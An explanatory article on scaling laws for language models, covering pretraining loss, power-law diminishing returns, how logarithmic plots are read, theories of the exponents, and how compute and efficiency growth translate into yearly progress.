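# Power-law diminishing returns and the idea of a hard wall in AI scaling

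## What scaling laws measure and what the dispute is about

A scaling law is an equation that relates an AI model's error to the resources used to train it. Researchers fit these equations to the results of small training runs and use them to predict the results of larger ones. The best-known scaling laws concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Their error falls smoothly as developers train bigger models on more text with more computing power, but each additional unit of computing power reduces the error by less than the one before. Engineers and commentators disagree about whether these diminishing returns mean that progress has hit a "wall". Some of the disagreement is about facts, and much of it comes from how people draw and read the curves.

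### Pretraining and its loss

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a comma. Its output depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and a large model has many billions of them. Developers set these numbers by training, and the first stage is pretraining. Greene's *Compression and Intelligence* (2026) describes how developers begin with random parameters and feed the model sequences of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and a formula scores these probabilities against the actual next token. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how each parameter contributed to the score, and the training program shifts each parameter slightly to make the true text more probable.

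In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the same process as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent because good predictions shorten the code needed to store a text. By the formula Greene gives, a token to which the model assigned a probability of one half takes one bit to store, while a token to which it assigned 1 in 1,024 takes ten.

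The score is the pretraining loss, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token for simplicity.

| Text so far | True next word | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
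| I really like | chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The loss on this sentence is the average of the last column, 2.00. A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.05 would score 1.77. Lower is better, and a model that gave every true word a probability of 1 would score zero. The logarithm makes the penalty grow without limit as the probability of the true word approaches zero. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of this, a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable.

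Researchers also call this average the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 7.4, which means the model was on average as unsure as if it had been guessing among 7.4 equally likely words. Some researchers use base-2 logarithms and report the loss in bits, which changes only the unit.

Small differences in log-perplexity can matter. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives values from OpenAI's own measurements of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. This means the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

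Those values are much lower than the 2.00 of the chocolate sentence, partly because they were measured on computer code, which is more predictable than most prose. OpenAI scored its models on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Held-out data is kept out of training so that a model can't score well by memorizing it. A loss has meaning only relative to a particular test text. It also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists this as one reason scores from different model families are hard to compare.

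Loss is also not the same as ability, although *Small-Scale Experiments*, a 2026 paper on scaling, reports that models trained on the same data to equal loss have similar capabilities, even when they differ in size or architecture. After pretraining, developers put models through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Pretraining loss does not account for this stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to RL.

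### Compute, parameters and data

Three quantities describe the size of a pretraining run: the number of parameters in the model (N), the number of tokens it is trained on (D) and the compute (C), which is the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP. Every token passes through the model's parameters, so compute is roughly proportional to N times D. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives this as C ≈ κND, where the constant κ depends on the architecture. Researchers usually take κ to be about 6 for a standard language model. The experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) use up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. With κ at 6, that would be enough to train a model of 400 million parameters on about 4 billion tokens.

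With a fixed compute budget, a developer who wants a larger model has to train it on less text. A model with too few parameters can't represent what the text contains, while too few tokens leave the parameters undertrained. Zhao derives the best split for a simple form of the law that adds together the loss from each shortage. If extra parameters and extra tokens reduce loss at the same rate, a hundredfold increase in compute should go into ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. A curve of loss against compute assumes a good split at every budget. Badly balanced runs lie above the curve, and their extra loss is evidence about the split rather than about what compute can achieve.

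### Fitting a curve and extending it

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, published the first systematic study of these relations for language models in 2020. In the notation that Zhao uses, the basic law is

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where L(C) is the loss at compute C. L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, and the second term is the excess loss, the part that scaling can remove. A sets the starting height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast the excess loss shrinks.

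Researchers estimate L∞, A and α from experiments rather than deriving them from theory. They train a series of small models at different budgets, record the loss of each, and find the values that bring the equation closest to the measurements. They can then put a much larger C into the equation to forecast the loss before paying for the run. To test the fit, Zhao recommends leaving out some of the larger runs and checking whether the equation predicts their losses.

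Scaling laws are less general than the word "law" suggests. Zhao calls them empirical regularities within a controlled family of experiments, useful as long as the architecture, data mixture, tokenizer and test stay comparable. Fitting them also involves judgement. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed earlier studies and found that they reach different conclusions on questions as basic as how many tokens to use per parameter. A team's choice of equation, training setup and optimization method can each change the result.

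### Reading logarithmic axes

On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal additions, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 20 to 30. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Researchers use logarithmic axes for compute because their training runs span many powers of ten, and on an ordinary axis all but the largest runs would be crowded together near zero.

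What a straight line means depends on how many of the axes are logarithmic. If only the compute axis is, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same amount, say 0.5 each time. This is a log-linear relation. If both axes are logarithmic, a straight line means that every tenfold increase lowers the loss by the same percentage, and this is a power law. Taking logarithms in the equation above shows why:

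log(L(C) − L∞) = log A − α · log C

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. The quantity on the left is the excess loss. A plot of the total loss instead bends as it nears the floor. The 2026 paper *On the origin of neural scaling laws* warns that leaving the floor out of the fit gives exponents that are far too small.

People misread such plots outside AI as well. Statistics By Jim, a teaching website, discusses a plot of mammals' body mass against their metabolic rate. The points form a straight line on logarithmic axes because the relation is a power law. With the exponent of about three quarters that biologists commonly cite, an animal 10,000 times heavier burns only 1,000 times as much energy. A reader who overlooks the logarithmic axes may wrongly conclude that a gram of elephant burns as much energy as a gram of mouse.

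### The same numbers on two kinds of axes

Suppose a laboratory trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and the loss falls by 20% each time. The numbers are made up, and the floor on the loss is zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Compute (arbitrary units) | Loss | Fall since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | – |
| 10 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
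| 1,000 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 2.05 | 0.51 |

If these points are plotted on linear axes, with a compute axis ten centimetres long, the first four models fall within the first centimetre, and the first three within the first millimetre. The curve drops almost vertically along the left edge from 5.00 to 2.56. Over the remaining nine centimetres, which represent nine tenths of the largest budget, it falls only to 2.05, and most people would say it has flattened out.

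When both axes are logarithmic, the five points are evenly spaced on a straight line, each lower than the last by the same step. The plot doesn't show that the fifth model improved less per unit of added compute than the second. When only the compute axis is logarithmic, the points form a gentle curve because the drops shrink from 1.00 to 0.51. Over a short range, measurement noise can hide that curve, so Chang's lecture slides, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, treat "power law vs linear-log?" as an open question about the published curves.

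### Two readings, and a third claim

Someone looking at the first picture may say that scaling is failing, because a tenfold increase in the laboratory's budget produced half the improvement that the first tenfold increase did. Someone looking at the second may say that nothing has changed, because the last model's loss exactly matched what the earlier models implied. Both are using the same table, and both should predict a loss of 1.64 at 100,000 units. They disagree about whether to call that result disappointing, which depends on two things the table doesn't include: what compute costs and what a lower loss is worth.

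Lu (2026) says in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the laws make progress predictable despite diminishing returns. In public, predictable progress and diminishing returns more often appear as opposing positions. In November 2026 Constantin reported in *Stanford AI100 report* (2026) that a Stanford study described scaling as "hitting limits". Less than two weeks later Raschka welcomed OpenAI's loss figures as support for the view that pretraining is not plateauing. Raschka also wanted to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which is needed to show the effect of compute alone. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and loss can fall over time because developers used more compute, found better methods or collected better data.

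Writers also use the word "wall" to mean different things. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, a 2026 paper that considers current scaling unsustainable, reserves it for a negative exponent, where more data makes the model worse. By that definition, severely diminishing returns are not a wall. But one reader, in notes on essays by the philosopher Toby Ord, writes that the poor returns under the existing laws mean progress "will hit a wall" unless something new turns up.

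Neither graph settles whether progress has a real ceiling. The flattening on ordinary axes is no evidence for one, since a power law with a floor of zero also flattens while continuing to fall. The straight line on logarithmic axes is only weak evidence against one, because it covers only the measured range. The made-up laboratory could fit its five points with a different law, one with a floor of 0.5 and an excess loss that starts at 4.54 and shrinks by 23.4% with each tenfold increase. That law stays within 0.04 of every loss in the table, and modest measurement noise could account for the difference. At 100,000 units the two forecasts are still only 0.06 apart. After ten tenfold increases from the first model, the original law gives a loss of 0.54 and the alternative 0.82. From there the alternative can fall by only about 0.32 more, while the original can keep falling towards zero. For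 real models the position of the floor is an open question, and Larsen and colleagues list "unknown floor" among the four difficulties that Pachocki raised about using loss to set limits on AI development.

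## What a power law says about each further unit of compute

Without a floor, the scaling law becomes a pure power law:

L = A · C^(−α)

A is the loss at one unit of compute, and the exponent α is positive. The floor matters a great deal at very large amounts of compute, but leaving it out makes it easier to see how returns shrink.

### Three meanings of "return"

The derivative of the loss gives the marginal return, the improvement from one more unit of compute:

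dL/dC = −α · A · C^(−α−1) = −α · L/C

The minus sign means that the loss falls as compute grows. Each further unit lowers it by about α · L/C, which shrinks along the whole curve because L falls while C rises. With an exponent of 0.05, the next unit after a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about one-eleventh as much as before. Almost all of that decline comes from the C in the denominator. A larger exponent means that the loss falls by a larger fraction with each doubling of compute, but it also makes the return on each further unit shrink faster. With an exponent of 1, where each doubling halves the loss, the next unit after a tenfold increase lowers the loss by one-hundredth as much as before.

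Dividing the loss at 2C by the loss at C gives 2^(−α). This ratio doesn't depend on C, so every doubling of compute reduces the loss by the same percentage. For this reason, Lu calls the scaling law a "ratio law". It describes how loss changes relative to compute but doesn't guarantee any level of ability for a given budget.

The table follows a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05 and an invented starting loss of 4.

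| Compute | Loss | Fall since previous row | Fall per added unit | Share of loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.000 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3.864 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 3.732 | 0.132 | 0.066 | 3.4% |
| 8 | 3.605 | 0.127 | 0.032 | 3.4% |
| 16 | 3.482 | 0.123 | 0.015 | 3.4% |

The return per unit of compute roughly halves from row to row. Each doubling of compute also lowers the loss by fewer points than the doubling before it, but only 3.4% fewer. Every doubling removes the same share of the remaining loss.

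In a law with a floor, "what remains" means the excess loss. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) uses this sense to compare children with GPT-2, a small and old type of language model. Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. A given proportional increase in data always removed the same share of the excess loss. Frank calculated the equivalent share for children from parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say, and it rose with age. The two measures of loss differ, and part of the children's rise could come from the way a vocabulary list fills up. But the comparison shows that constant proportional returns are a property of these models' training and that learning doesn't have to work that way.

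### The measurements of 2020

The exponent of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, not counting parameters that encode vocabulary and word position. The training sets contained 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The researchers measured how the loss on held-out text depended on each resource when the others were not limiting the model.

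Each relation was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. The compute trend covered eight orders of magnitude, but the data trend covered only a little over two. Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

Kaplan and colleagues first found a raw exponent of 0.057 for compute, using the same batch size (the number of tokens a model processes before each parameter update) for most runs. They then estimated how little compute each run would have needed with more efficient batch sizes. This lowered the exponent to 0.050, the value they recommended for forecasts.

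"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reports no deviation from the trend at the largest scales tested. It predicts one eventually, because natural language is partly unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero. The paper's laws for compute and data would contradict each other at roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, so it concludes that the laws must fail by then.

### What an exponent of 0.05 means

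Turning the power law around gives the compute needed for a chosen loss:

C = (A/L)^(1/α)

With an exponent of 0.05, 1/α is 20. Halving the loss therefore takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million.

| Exponent | Cut in loss from doubling compute | Cut from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.4% | 10.9% | 1,048,576 times |
| 0.057 | 3.9% | 12.3% | about 190,000 times |
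| 0.1 | 6.7% | 20.6% | 1,024 times |
| 0.5 | 29.3% | 68.4% | 4 times |

The last column is very sensitive to the exponent. The exponents 0.050 and 0.057 differ only because of how Kaplan and colleagues treated batch size, but switching between them changes the compute needed to halve the loss more than fivefold. The effect of a single doubling is almost the same for both. The figure of one million is best read as a rough illustration, particularly since nobody knows whether the law would hold over that whole range.

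*The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that the diminishing returns are hard to see in the original graphs. On the compute graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. The vertical axis covers about half an order of magnitude and the horizontal axis covers many, but the plotting software stretched both to fill the frame, so the line runs from corner to corner. A line with a much larger exponent would have looked the same. Ord also estimates that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Under a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05, each step would have cut the loss by 19%.

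### Why a power law can look log-linear

While the total fall in loss is small, a power law is hard to tell from a log-linear relation, because a fixed percentage drop in loss with each tenfold increase in compute is nearly the same as a drop of a fixed number of points. When compute grows by a factor of C, a power law multiplies loss by C^(−α), or e^(−α ln C). This is close to 1 − α ln C, which is log-linear, as long as α ln C is small. The largest omitted term is (α ln C)²/2. With an exponent of 0.05, that term is less than 0.01 after a tenfold increase in compute and about 0.24 after a millionfold increase.

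For a power law that starts at a loss of 4, the closest log-linear curve stays within about 0.025 of it over a thousandfold range of compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random numbers used in training shifts the loss by about 0.02, so a few models trained across that range would hardly be enough to tell the two curves apart. Over eight orders of magnitude, the largest gap grows to about 0.14, which a careful experiment would detect.

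Other curves diverge sooner. Every curve in the next table starts at 4.00 and falls to 3.57 with the first tenfold increase in compute. The saturating curve is a power law with a floor of 3.

| Compute | Power law | Log-linear | Exponential | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 3.13 | 1.13 | 3.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 2.70 | 0.00 | 3.18 |
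| 10,000 | 2.52 | 2.26 | 0.00 | 3.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 0.00 | 3.03 |

The exponential curve drops so fast because it removes a fixed share of the loss with every added unit of compute, while the power law removes a fixed share only with every doubling. The log-linear curve would reach zero after a little more than nine tenfold increases and then turn negative, which is impossible for a loss, so it can only be a local approximation. In every column the return per unit of compute falls from the start, so this decline doesn't identify which curve a laboratory is following.

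*On the origin of neural scaling laws* compares power-law and exponential fits, both with a floor. When the researchers varied the amount of data, the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller. When they varied model size, it was 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception. This is good evidence against an exponential, but it is a weak test of the power law because it doesn't rule out slower curves, including a log-linear one over a limited range.

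### Why power laws appear at all

Kaplan and colleagues admitted in 2020 that they had no solid theoretical understanding of their scaling laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them. Villalobos's *scaling laws literature review* (2023) notes that earlier theoretical analyses often predicted an exponent of 1 or 1/2 for data, but measured exponents are usually below 1/2. The origin of the laws was still in dispute in September 2026, according to *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026).

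The mainstream explanation is that the power law comes from the data. Language contains a few very common patterns and a long tail of rare ones. A model learns the common patterns first, and each later one removes less of the remaining error. Zhao calculates that if the error left after learning m patterns shrinks as m^(−r), and the number of patterns learned grows as C^γ, the excess loss shrinks as C^(−rγ). With invented values of 0.1 for r and 0.5 for γ, the exponent is 0.05. Zhao presents this as a possible mechanism and warns that you can't tell from a fitted power law which mechanism produced it.

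*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of explanation into a numerical prediction. The correlation between words in a text shrinks with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). With P tokens of training data, random noise in the measured correlations shrinks as P^(−1/2). A model can only use correlations that stand out from the noise, so the distance over which it can use context grows as P^(1/(2β)). Longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token, following another power law with exponent γ (unrelated to Zhao's γ). The excess loss should therefore fall as P^(−γ/(2β)).

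Both exponents are properties of the text, so the prediction has no free parameters. It matched the measured slopes for two types of model trained on simple generated stories and on Wikipedia articles. These datasets are small by current standards. The theory also covers only the case where data is the limiting resource, so it doesn't directly explain the exponent for compute.

Other results suggest that the loss can follow a power law even when nothing in the data does. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained small Transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 randomly connected points. The walks contained no power law, but the loss still followed one, with exponents of about 1.0 for model size and 0.75 for data.

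In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) go further and argue that the architecture fixes the exponents. Part of their argument concerns softmax, the function that turns a network's internal scores into probabilities. To make a confident prediction, the network needs scores with a large typical size, s. Once predictions are sharp, the loss falls as 1/s. Training increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of that curve, 1/s², so s grows more slowly as the model improves. As a result, s grows as the cube root of training time t, and the loss falls as t^(−1/3).

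Liu and colleagues found the same exponent in toy networks whenever at least one softmax, even in a middle layer, had to produce a sharply peaked distribution. Without that requirement, the networks behaved almost linearly and their loss converged exponentially. Attention heads select relevant earlier tokens, and in Pythia, a family of open language models, the scores in some of these heads grew at close to the predicted rate.

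Liu and Gore combine this with two other effects, which make the loss fall in inverse proportion to the network's width and to its depth. The width effect comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. The evidence here is weaker. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a measured width exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1, but notes that this measurement doesn't establish what drives the loss throughout the network.

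If all three effects hold, excess loss falls as the cube root of both parameters and data. In a well-balanced run, parameters and data each grow as the square root of compute, so the compute exponent is 1/6 and halving the excess loss would take only 64 times the compute. This exponent is closer to the 2020 result than it looks, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss without a floor. When excess loss is 30% of the total, an exponent of 1/6 on the excess gives a slope of 0.05 on the total.

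If the exponent comes from the data, different data could make the curve steeper, but if the architecture fixes it, better data and tuning can only lower the whole curve, and a steeper one needs a different kind of model. The evidence is mixed. *On the origin* trained models on progressively simplified language and found that the exponent for model size changed steadily while the one for data stayed near 0.5. Liu and Gore suggest that both explanations may be right at different stages of training. Statistics of language give data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, which fit early training, while later training is closer to 1/3.

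### Diminishing returns from the first data point

None of these explanations includes an initial period of constant returns per unit of compute. Because the relations are power laws, "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale," as Kaplan and colleagues wrote in the paper that made scaling laws famous. The law therefore predicts that the latest model will gain less per unit of compute than its predecessor, so a report that it did is no sign that anything has changed.

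A change in the trend would show up in the exponent. A laboratory can estimate the exponent from two comparable runs by dividing the fall in the logarithm of the loss by the rise in the logarithm of compute. Suppose its models have losses of 3.00 with 100 units of compute, 2.67 with 1,000 and 2.38 with 10,000. The exponent is 0.05 in both steps, even though the gain per added unit is 11 times smaller in the second. If the third model's loss were 2.55 instead, the exponent would drop to 0.02 in the second step, and the trend would have changed.

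Estimating the exponent reliably requires a large enough increase in compute between loss measurements. An error of 0.02 in each loss could shift the estimate by less than 0.01 over a tenfold increase, but by about 0.02, nearly half the exponent's value, over a single doubling.

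## Why exponentially growing compute gives steady gains

A scaling law relates loss to compute and does not include time, but most people judge AI by how much better the models get each year. To turn the law into yearly progress, one must know how fast developers increase their compute.

### Putting time into the law

Suppose a developer starts with compute C₀ and multiplies it by a constant factor g each year. After t years, compute is

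C(t) = C₀ · g^t

If compute after t years is C₀ · gᵗ, its logarithm is log C₀ + t · log g. This rises by the same amount every year, so compute moves along a logarithmic axis at a constant speed.

If performance is log-linear in compute, with a score S = a + b · log C, then

S(t) = a + b · log C₀ + (b · log g) · t

Only the last term changes, so the score rises by b · log g a year. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, fivefold yearly growth adds 7 points every year.

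For a power law, call the excess loss X, so that X = A · C^(−α). Putting C(t) into this gives

X(t) = X₀ · g^(−αt)

where X₀ is the excess loss at the start. Each year multiplies the excess loss by g^(−α), and so removes the same percentage of whatever is left.

The exponent of 0.154 comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. At that exponent, growing compute fivefold a year removes about 22% of the remaining excess loss each year, while doubling it removes about 10%. Halving the excess loss requires 90 times the compute, which takes 2.8 years at fivefold growth and 6.5 years at twofold growth.

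The table compares these two developers with a third, who adds four units of compute every year. All three start with one unit and an excess loss of 1.

| Year | Fivefold growth: compute | Excess loss | Twofold growth: compute | Excess loss | Four units a year: compute | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.78 | 2 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.61 | 4 | 0.81 | 9 | 0.71 |
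| 3 | 125 | 0.48 | 8 | 0.73 | 13 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 625 | 0.37 | 16 | 0.65 | 17 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 0.29 | 32 | 0.59 | 21 | 0.63 |

The third developer matches the first for one year and then falls behind. The four units it adds each year are a shrinking proportion of the total, so the yearly cut in excess loss drops from 22% in the first year to 9% in the second and 3% in the fifth. After many years, the cut in year t is roughly α/t, which is less than 1% by year 20.

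The gains from fivefold growth are steady only as a percentage. In points, they shrink from 0.22 in the first year to 0.08 in the fifth. They also depend on the exponent, which varies between experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 for small models with a different tokenizer and different data from those of Hoffmann and colleagues. With that exponent, fivefold growth would remove 14% a year instead of 22%.

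### When the input slows

Suppose the first developer can't get enough chips after year three, and compute only doubles in each of the next three years. This is an input slowdown. The excess loss falls by 22% a year through year three and by 10% a year afterward, so a chart of loss against dates bends at year three. By year six, the developer has 1,000 units of compute and an excess loss of 0.35. With uninterrupted fivefold growth, it would have reached 1,000 units after 4.3 years with the same excess loss, so the slowdown doesn't show on a chart of loss against compute.

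A change in the scaling law itself could produce the same chart of loss against date. If compute kept growing fivefold a year but the exponent dropped to 0.066 at year three, the excess loss would also fall by 10% a year and reach 0.35 at year six. By then the developer would have used 15,625 units of compute instead of 1,000, so the compute figures are needed to tell which of the two happened.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied this reasoning to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew exponentially. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve at a rate set by the compute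 available for experiments. If both trends have been exponential, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. (Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of fivefold yearly growth is about 2.2-fold.)

Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of this model on two families of open language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share their training methods. In both families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the slopes were similar. The trend flattened slightly at the highest compute, partly because the larger models had too little training data for their size. The researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

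They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. With this slowdown, models reached a one-month time horizon four years later than under the 2019–2025 trend. At 80% reliability instead of 50%, the delay was seven years, because that milestone is further off and more of the progress towards it has to happen after compute growth slows. The scenario is mainly illustrative. It assumes that compute, rather than the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a large speed-up from AI doing the research.

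### How fast compute is growing

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. That is a doubling every 5.2 months and a total increase of about 10,000 times. The 90% confidence interval is 4× to 6× a year. With an exponent of 0.154, growth in that range would remove between 19% and 24% of the excess loss each year. The recent trend is less certain because there is little data on closed models after early 2025.

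Most of the growth in compute has come from higher spending. Training costs have grown 3.5× a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that total compute spending was still growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI.

Growth in compute may slow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the chip supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a simple example in which two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. They would hold about 80% within five years, and from then on their compute could hardly grow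 faster than the industry's.

Longer training runs have also contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. They could compensate by using more chips at once.

If compute growth fell from 5× a year to 2.5×, the yearly cut in excess loss would fall from 22% to 13%, a marked slowdown but not a halt. Epoch AI notes that companies would keep adding to their stock of compute for years even if spending on chips stopped growing.

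### Effective compute

Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho explains the usual way to count this. If a new method reaches an old model's performance with a third of the training compute, its efficiency gain is 3. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If efficiency grows by a factor of h each year, the law becomes

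X(t) = X₀ · (g · h)^(−αt)

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold and the excess loss falls by 34% a year. If compute didn't grow, efficiency gains alone would still reduce the excess loss by 16% a year. This matters for interpreting recent progress because, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

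Nobody knows h well. The estimates Ho collected, mostly for pretraining, range from 3× to 20× a year. Ho's own best guess, which includes later training stages such as RL, is about 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Most studies take a few models with known compute and similar performance and measure how the required compute fell over time, so one unusual pair of models can badly distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

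Patel and Han ran a controlled experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The earliest text collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, and the latest contained pages that a trained classifier had selected as useful from scrapes of the whole web. Because the training text varied, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on loss.

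At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain over the six years, and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a 44-fold gain, or about 1.9× a year. Ho's best guess of 10× a year would compound to a millionfold gain over six years.

Part of this difference arises because Patel and Han left out RL and the leading companies' private methods. Their experiments were also tiny by frontier standards, since Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute. They suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because large models have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also argue that model research helped mainly by making very large training runs stable and fast enough to be possible, a benefit that experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure.

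### Methods that work better at scale

Effective compute is a simple product only if a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. On logarithmic axes, such a method shifts the scaling curve sideways, while a method whose savings vary with scale changes the curve's slope. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates scale dependence with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as a standard model at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

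The reason is visible in the power law. Suppose the excess loss is A₁ · C^(−α₁) with the old method and A₂ · C^(−α₂) with the new one. To match the old method at compute C, the new one needs compute proportional to C^(α₁/α₂). The efficiency gain therefore grows as

C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.2, so it quadruples with every thousandfold increase in compute. Even if researchers invented nothing more, they would still measure algorithmic progress every year as long as compute kept growing.

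An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of this measured progress came from improvements whose benefit grows with scale. They trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Removing several refinements made to the Transformer since 2017 hardly changed its scaling exponent. But the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an excess loss of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5.

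Their curves give a total gain of 3,360-fold when extended to 2023 levels of compute. On a logarithmic scale, two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this gain: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better split of compute between parameters and data. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. These are long extrapolations because, as Ho points out, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale at which the largest gains appear.

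Gundlach and colleagues also show that the yearly rate of improvement depends heavily on the baseline. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, the efficiency gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. A claim that efficiency improves threefold a year is therefore incomplete without a reference method and an amount of compute. If part of that threefold gain depends on scale, the 16% yearly fall in excess loss at constant compute, calculated above, would be too optimistic.

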